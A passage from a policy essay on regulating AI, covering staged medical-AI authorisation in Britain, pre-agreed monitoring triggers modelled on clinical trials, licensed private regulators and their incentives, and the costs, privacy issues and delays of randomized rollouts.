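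The repeat measurements were possible because a second engineer could return to the same chimney. A verifier can also ask a chatbot the same questions again or retest a sample of doctors, but can't rerun the year in which a user became depressed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), adds that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company with a verified report on catastrophic risks might use it to deflect questions about lost skills.

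### Staged authorisation and triggers agreed in advance

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposes releasing new medical AI gradually, an approach the MHRA compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would operate under close supervision and tight limits, and its developer would have to show that it worked safely in real use before getting fuller authorisation. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in service. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, suitable routes could include partnerships with hospitals and other providers that have shown they are ready to use AI, and manufacturers would report on performance more regularly.

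This would produce far more evidence than a single approval, but the best-prepared hospitals are probably the ones where a tool is least likely to go wrong. The scheme also has no comparison group. The MHRA could create one by choosing at random which of the ready hospitals receive a product first. That might turn the rollout into research that needs its own approvals, and the Health Research Authority (2026) has asked for more clarity about the boundary between the two. Under present rules, many products would fall outside the scheme because their makers themselves classify them as low-risk.

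As with lost skill, the monitoring would also have to cover the product's users. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge programme ai@cam, warns that a clinician can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made.

Monitoring changes what a firm does only if somebody has to act on the results. One solution is to agree in advance what action a given result will trigger. Medical trials have long done this. In 2002 American researchers stopped a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women after an average of 5.2 years, instead of the planned 8.5, because breast cancers had passed a limit set beforehand. The excess was 8 cases a year per 10,000 women, which no doctor could have noticed among her own patients. Millions of women were taking the hormones, partly because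 studies without random assignment had suggested they protected the heart, but the trial found slightly more heart disease among the women who took them.

If a regulator checks accumulating data ten times and acts whenever a check crosses the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Trial designers therefore demand much stronger evidence at the early checks, which delays the response to a real harm. Whoever sets the trigger for action also has to do so before anyone knows much about the product.

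Some medical regulators already use a related tool called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make to a device and explains how it will assess their effects, so that the regulator can approve them together. Commissioners at a March meeting agreed on the need to consider how monitoring after release should fit into these plans, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026). A plan could also state which results would require the manufacturer to undo a change.

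### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would hand much of this work to the licensed private regulators described at the start. AI companies could choose which one to hire, and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and the government would check the outcomes. In banking, for example, the government might audit random samples of transactions to see how much money laundering each private regulator's clients had let through, then suspend or revoke the licences of the regulators that did badly. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will attract the money and talent to invent better tests than a government could.

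*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their idea, would make participation voluntary. AI developers that joined would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

The weak point is the private regulator's incentive to please the companies that pay it. Credit rating agencies were also paid by the companies they rated, and the US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to examine how governments should pay private regulators. If governments pay only for catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to be just careful enough to avoid being caught, and the regulators lose their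 reason to improve their tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

Both safeguards require the government to discover what a private regulator missed. That is feasible for car accidents and perhaps for money laundering. For lost skills or worse public reasoning, the government would need the staged releases and unaided tests described above before it could tell a good private regulator from a lenient one. Until then, companies choosing on cost would tend to pick the lenient one. Assigning private regulators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, might prevent this, but it would also remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on.

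Prevented misuse is even harder to measure. For the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark suggest licensing testers whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model isn't vulnerable to such misuse. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence. This is sensible, but the government would be regulating by expert judgement rather than an observed outcome.

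### Cost, privacy and delay

Companies can fairly object that this is expensive. Paying 230,000 people $10 each to take a short test every six months for two years would cost $9.2 million. That is less than 2% of a year's revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold in American law, but it would bankrupt many start-ups. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford analysis, describes audits as effective but expensive and raises the question of whether licensing would entrench existing companies. A threshold based on the number of users would exempt most small firms, which would have too few users for such a study anyway.

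The studies would also collect sensitive information, such as whether a user is depressed or a surgeon is losing skill. A chatbot company is poorly suited to hold such data, but a university or national statistics office could hold it and give the regulator only group averages, which are enough for the calculation. Doctors might still refuse to take part if they feared that a bad score could end their careers. If the regulator promised them anonymity, it could not warn a dangerous doctor's patients.

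The most serious objection to random rollout is that it delays beneficial tools. In the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. If a region that screens 200,000 women a year withheld the software from half of them for one year, it would find about 140 cancers later than it could have. Randomizing the order of installation does much less harm when a health service can't install the software everywhere at once, because some women would have to wait anyway. A chatbot feature can reach 20 million people in a day, so the comparison group loses something if the feature is good. The regulator can limit the loss by setting thresholds for both benefit and harm, and ending the comparison when the results pass either one.
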